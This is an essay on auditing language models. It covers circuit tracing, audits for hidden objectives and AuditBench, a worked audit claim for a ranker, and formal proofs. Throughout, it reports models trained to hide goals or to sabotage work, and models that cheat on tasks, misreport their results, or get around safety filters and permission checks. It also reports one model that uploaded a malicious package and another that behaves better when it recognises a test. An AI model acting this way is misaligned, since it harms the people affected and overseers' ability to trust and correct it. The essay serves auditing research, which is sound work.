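The researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and think even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because they chose the prompts and judged what counted as "satisfying", the figure doesn't mean that anyone understands a quarter of the model's behaviour. Auditors care most about the prompts on which a model misbehaves, and there is no reason to expect those to be the ones that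 researchers can trace.

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, found that a small part of the network, mostly in the early layers, can reconstruct the most likely next tokens. Auditors may therefore need surprisingly little of a model to reproduce its usual answers. That part is less helpful for finding rare failures. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of turning to something harmful at each of 500 tokens. It will do so in about 39 percent of its responses, but a circuit that reproduces only the most likely tokens will never show it.

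A circuit may also apply to only one way of phrasing a task. In the task with Mary and John, *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt that three language models answered correctly. The circuits changed systematically with the structure of the prompt, so the task had no single circuit. An auditor who relies on a published circuit should therefore check which sentence patterns the researchers used to find it.

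### Which audit questions have a reference algorithm?

| Audit question | Reference algorithm | A simpler safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model add correctly? | School addition | Give it a calculator |
| Does it sort lists correctly? | Any sorting program | Run the sorting program |
| Does it open only the files a user may see? | A lookup in the access list | Block other files in ordinary code |
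| Does a ranker ever penalise a page for an extra query word? | BM25's rule on repetition | None without worse rankings |
| Does the model report its own work honestly? | Only for some statements | Compare those statements with the logs |
| Is it harmless? | None | None |

Where an exact algorithm exists, running it is usually easier than proving that the model contains it. The model may not contain it anyway, since language models, for example, mostly don't add by the school method. Similarly, an assistant that can't reach a forbidden file doesn't need an internal access rule. Ranking is an exception, because the simple formula gives clearly worse results than the network.

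Honesty has no reference algorithm, because writing one would require defining what a model takes to be true. But some kinds of dishonesty can be checked for. The blogger peralice (2026) found in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had cheated on programming tasks and then described its solutions with numbers slightly different from those in its code. A short script that compares the two sets of numbers could catch this lie.

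### An audit with a known answer

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors can find a hidden aim planted in a model. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The documents described 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these errors. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

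Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model:

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A feature inside the model | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Features, and answers with forced openings | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no feature tools | Forced openings, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
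| 4 | Chat access only | Nothing; the team failed | More than 70 |

The features came from sparse autoencoders, close relatives of the crosscoders described earlier. To interpret a feature, investigators read the training texts on which it is most active. One researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which features became active. One of these features was most active on the invented documents, which made up only one in 10,000 of the texts supplied.

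Team 1's discovery didn't require any evidence from inside the model. Marks and colleagues later put the same sentence into an ordinary semantic search, which finds texts with similar meanings, and one of the invented documents came up in 20th place. The search used a small separate model, not the one under audit. The feature may simply have been responding to texts about AI behaviour.

Features did do better than semantic search from less obvious starting points. If an auditor began with a conversation in which the model had slipped chocolate into a recipe, semantic search usually failed, but the features still led to the documents. Marks and colleagues also found 83 features that were active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in more than 90 percent of ordinary chats. That list is short enough for a person to read, and two of the features on it concerned reward-model errors.

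The comparison between teams is rough, since they differed in size and experience. Team 4 lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered. Team 3 had the weights but only chatted with the model and searched the data. It succeeded in ten hours, so the data probably made the difference. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) draws the same conclusion. This is bad news for outside auditors, who mostly get the same kind of access as Team 4.

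No team recovered an algorithm. The internal evidence pointed them to suspicious training documents, and reading the documents did the rest.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess to it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making up to ten guesses per investigation.

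| Tools the agent had besides ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of the chat, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Forcing the opening of an answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Pushing internal vectors towards honesty | 22.3% |

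The three best tools work from outside the model. Tools that read or change internal vectors raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it. They made almost no difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned their behaviour from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

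These figures rank the tools by how well they worked for one agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent could fail even when a tool turned up good evidence, because it seldom used the tool, couldn't separate the signal from the noise, or drew no hypothesis from the evidence. A skilled person might learn more from the same tool output. Still, the agent did best without internal access, and anyone who claims that such access is the key to auditing has to explain why.

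Ordinary testing can also miss failures when its results are averaged. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each of these models and with each of two harmless ones. A human auditor reviewing the results classified all five correctly within two hours, but the agent's report and scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had collected clear evidence against the other two, including statements of intent, which was lost in averages over thousands of conversations. Causal scrubbing also relies on averages, so it can miss a rare failure in the same way.

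### Internal evidence in system cards and a real incident

A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran before releasing a model. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. Behavioural tests can show the actions, but the claim that the model is aware of this while it acts needs support from a causal experiment, because a model may not use information that investigators can decode from its internals.

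The same question came up three months later, this time over real damage. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment gave it to them. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model was really mistaken or had called the internet a simulation because that was convenient.

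The investigators got most of their answer from text. They edited the evidence in the transcript and reran the model from chosen points. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed single tool outputs, without the preceding context, to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to treat them as signs of a real system. By Anthropic's description, the interpretability analyses only "weakly suggested" that the model's statements might not match its internal state.

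Rerunning an edited transcript follows the same logic as patching but doesn't require a theory of where the model stores anything, which may be why it settled more questions. Anthropic also admits that it was wrong in July to make claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote, and that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

For the next model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) again credits monitoring and outside testers with the concrete findings. Monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses covered. An outside partner saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it shouldn't have reached. The card puts its analyses of the model's internals in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is. This makes sense because a model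 that recognises a test may behave better during it, so its behaviour alone can be misleading.

The November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 tries to measure this. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal readings connect awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card hardly estimates how, or how much, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, a reader doesn't know how far to discount the good results.

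Without looking inside the models, peralice measured an effect on one task that tempts them to cheat. Adding one line announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. (Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards.) This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But peralice changed the suspected cause and counted how often the models cheated, which a judge can't do by scoring awareness, however carefully.

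### Should auditors ask for a proof?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that AI systems will plausibly soon be as safety-critical as infrastructure that already has to meet high safety standards. It argues that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence that a system is safe. The approach it proposes has three components: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model.

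The weak points of a proof about a larger model are its model of the world and its specification. Bastani and colleagues could prove that a controller never loses at Pong because the rules of the game completely describe its world. Nobody has equations for how medical advice affects the person who reads it. A proof built on a poor model of that effect would be valid, but we would still learn little about patients from it. Supporters can answer that the burden of proof lies with the developer, and that a system nobody can vouch for should stay out of critical uses. I think the crux is whether to hold back systems that lack a proof, and people may disagree about that even if they agree about what a proof can and can't do.

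Developers currently argue from graded judgements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and supports this with four narrower claims, each of which rates the danger as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Such claims are stronger in combination. If each of four pieces of evidence makes the danger three times less likely, together they make it 81 times less likely, provided that they don't all fail for the same reason. Behavioural tests tend to fail together, because a model that recognises one test may recognise the others. Evidence from inside the model can also be wrong, but often for different reasons, so even weak evidence of this kind may be worth having.

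This bears on how much of a model researchers should try to explain. The argument for reverse-engineering all of it is that a rare harmful behaviour can sit in any part left unexplained. Gao and colleagues' sparse networks are an expensive step in that direction. The argument for partial, practical uses is that an auditor looking for a fault needs only one good lead, as Team 1 did. Partial understanding has the better record so far, but although it can reveal a fault, it can't show that a model has none, which is usually what a company wants to show before releasing one.

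### Proofs that AI systems write

Finding a proof about a network used to take specialists a lot of work, but it is getting easier. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it in a form a computer can check line by line.

Similar tools already work on software. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) verifies a program that works out the rules of a simple machine from the answers to queries about it. The proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step. When the project began, AI models invented theorems that didn't exist, so the researchers wrote the core proofs themselves. In a later revision, a coding agent added theorems stating that the program's answer is correct, as small as possible and unique.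 Lean checked all the proofs, but human reviewers still had to check that the theorem statements expressed the properties they wanted.

The most direct attempt for networks is *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in Lean. It could be used for the kind of proof that Gross and colleagues produced, with an AI system writing the mathematical argument for each new design. The AI system might also find patterns that people had missed in the leftover parts of a network, and so explain why small errors cancel instead of building up.

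Making proofs easier to produce doesn't remove the main obstacles. An auditor who can't define honesty can't state a theorem about it. Some theorems that an auditor would like to prove are false. For example, TAS-B sometimes lowers a page's score when the page gains an extra query word, so a prover can at most find the counterexample. A better prover may also find a tighter bound on the unexplained remainder, but it can't shrink the remainder itself, which is fixed by the weights. And a computer has to check every step, so a proof that goes through 10³⁰ cases is useless however quickly an AI system can write the program that generates it.

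### A worked audit claim for a ranker

Suppose a company runs MiniLM on its help site, and its writers complain that adding a word people search for sometimes makes a page drop in the results. The company can take an exact requirement from BM25's rule on repetition. Replacing a word outside the query with a query word should never lower the page's score, unless the query word's rarity weight is negative.

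The auditor lists the site's 1,000 most frequent queries and the 100 candidate pages for each. If a query has three words and a page has 60, there are at most 180 single-word replacements per page, or 18 million in total. Boytsov and Kolter's BERT ranker took 15 seconds per 1,000 passages, and at that speed the full run would take 75 hours. MiniLM is smaller and should need less time. The auditor can therefore try every case. Because this runs the actual program, the result includes its rounding errors.

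Say the score falls in 2 percent of the cases and never by more than 0.8 points. (Both numbers are invented.) The claim could then read:

| Part of the claim | What the auditor writes |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | BM25's rule on repetition is the requirement. Experiments suggest that the ranker computes something similar, though plain TF-IDF is also possible. |
| Inputs | 1,000 listed queries, 100 listed pages for each, one replaced word |
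| Proved on these inputs | The score falls in 2% of cases, by at most 0.8 points |
| Measured remainder | A BM25-like surrogate correlates with the ranker at 0.82 on five-token web queries. Nobody has bounded its largest error. |
| Recheck after | Any change to the weights, the tokeniser or the number format; any new page or query |
| Not covered | Two or more replaced words, pages outside the list, and whether the top page answers the question |

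The 0.8-point figure is useful even though the ranker breaks the rule, because a page that leads the next one by more than 0.8 points can't fall behind it through a single replacement of this kind. The company can also tell its writers that their complaint is justified, but only for about one edit in fifty.

The proof doesn't use the BM25 account of the ranker's internals, but that account helps the auditor decide what to try next. The auditor has to be selective because the checking time rises so fast. Checking every pair of replacements would take about nine months at the same speed, and a page author who can replace any number of the 60 words has about 10³⁶ versions to choose from. Pages that already repeat the query word many times are good candidates, because TAS-B often failed on them. Very long pages are too, because the evidence on whether MiniLM corrects for length as BM25 does is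 contradictory.

The whole table must be rechecked whenever the weights change, even after a little extra training, so the auditor should record a digital fingerprint of the weights with the result. A new page only adds cases to check, and the old ones stay proved. But new pages can slowly undermine the comparison with BM25, because BM25 recalculates how rare each word is whenever the collection changes, while MiniLM keeps the values it stored in training. If the company launches a product whose name then appears on half of its pages, BM25 will give that name almost no weight, but MiniLM may still treat it as rare.
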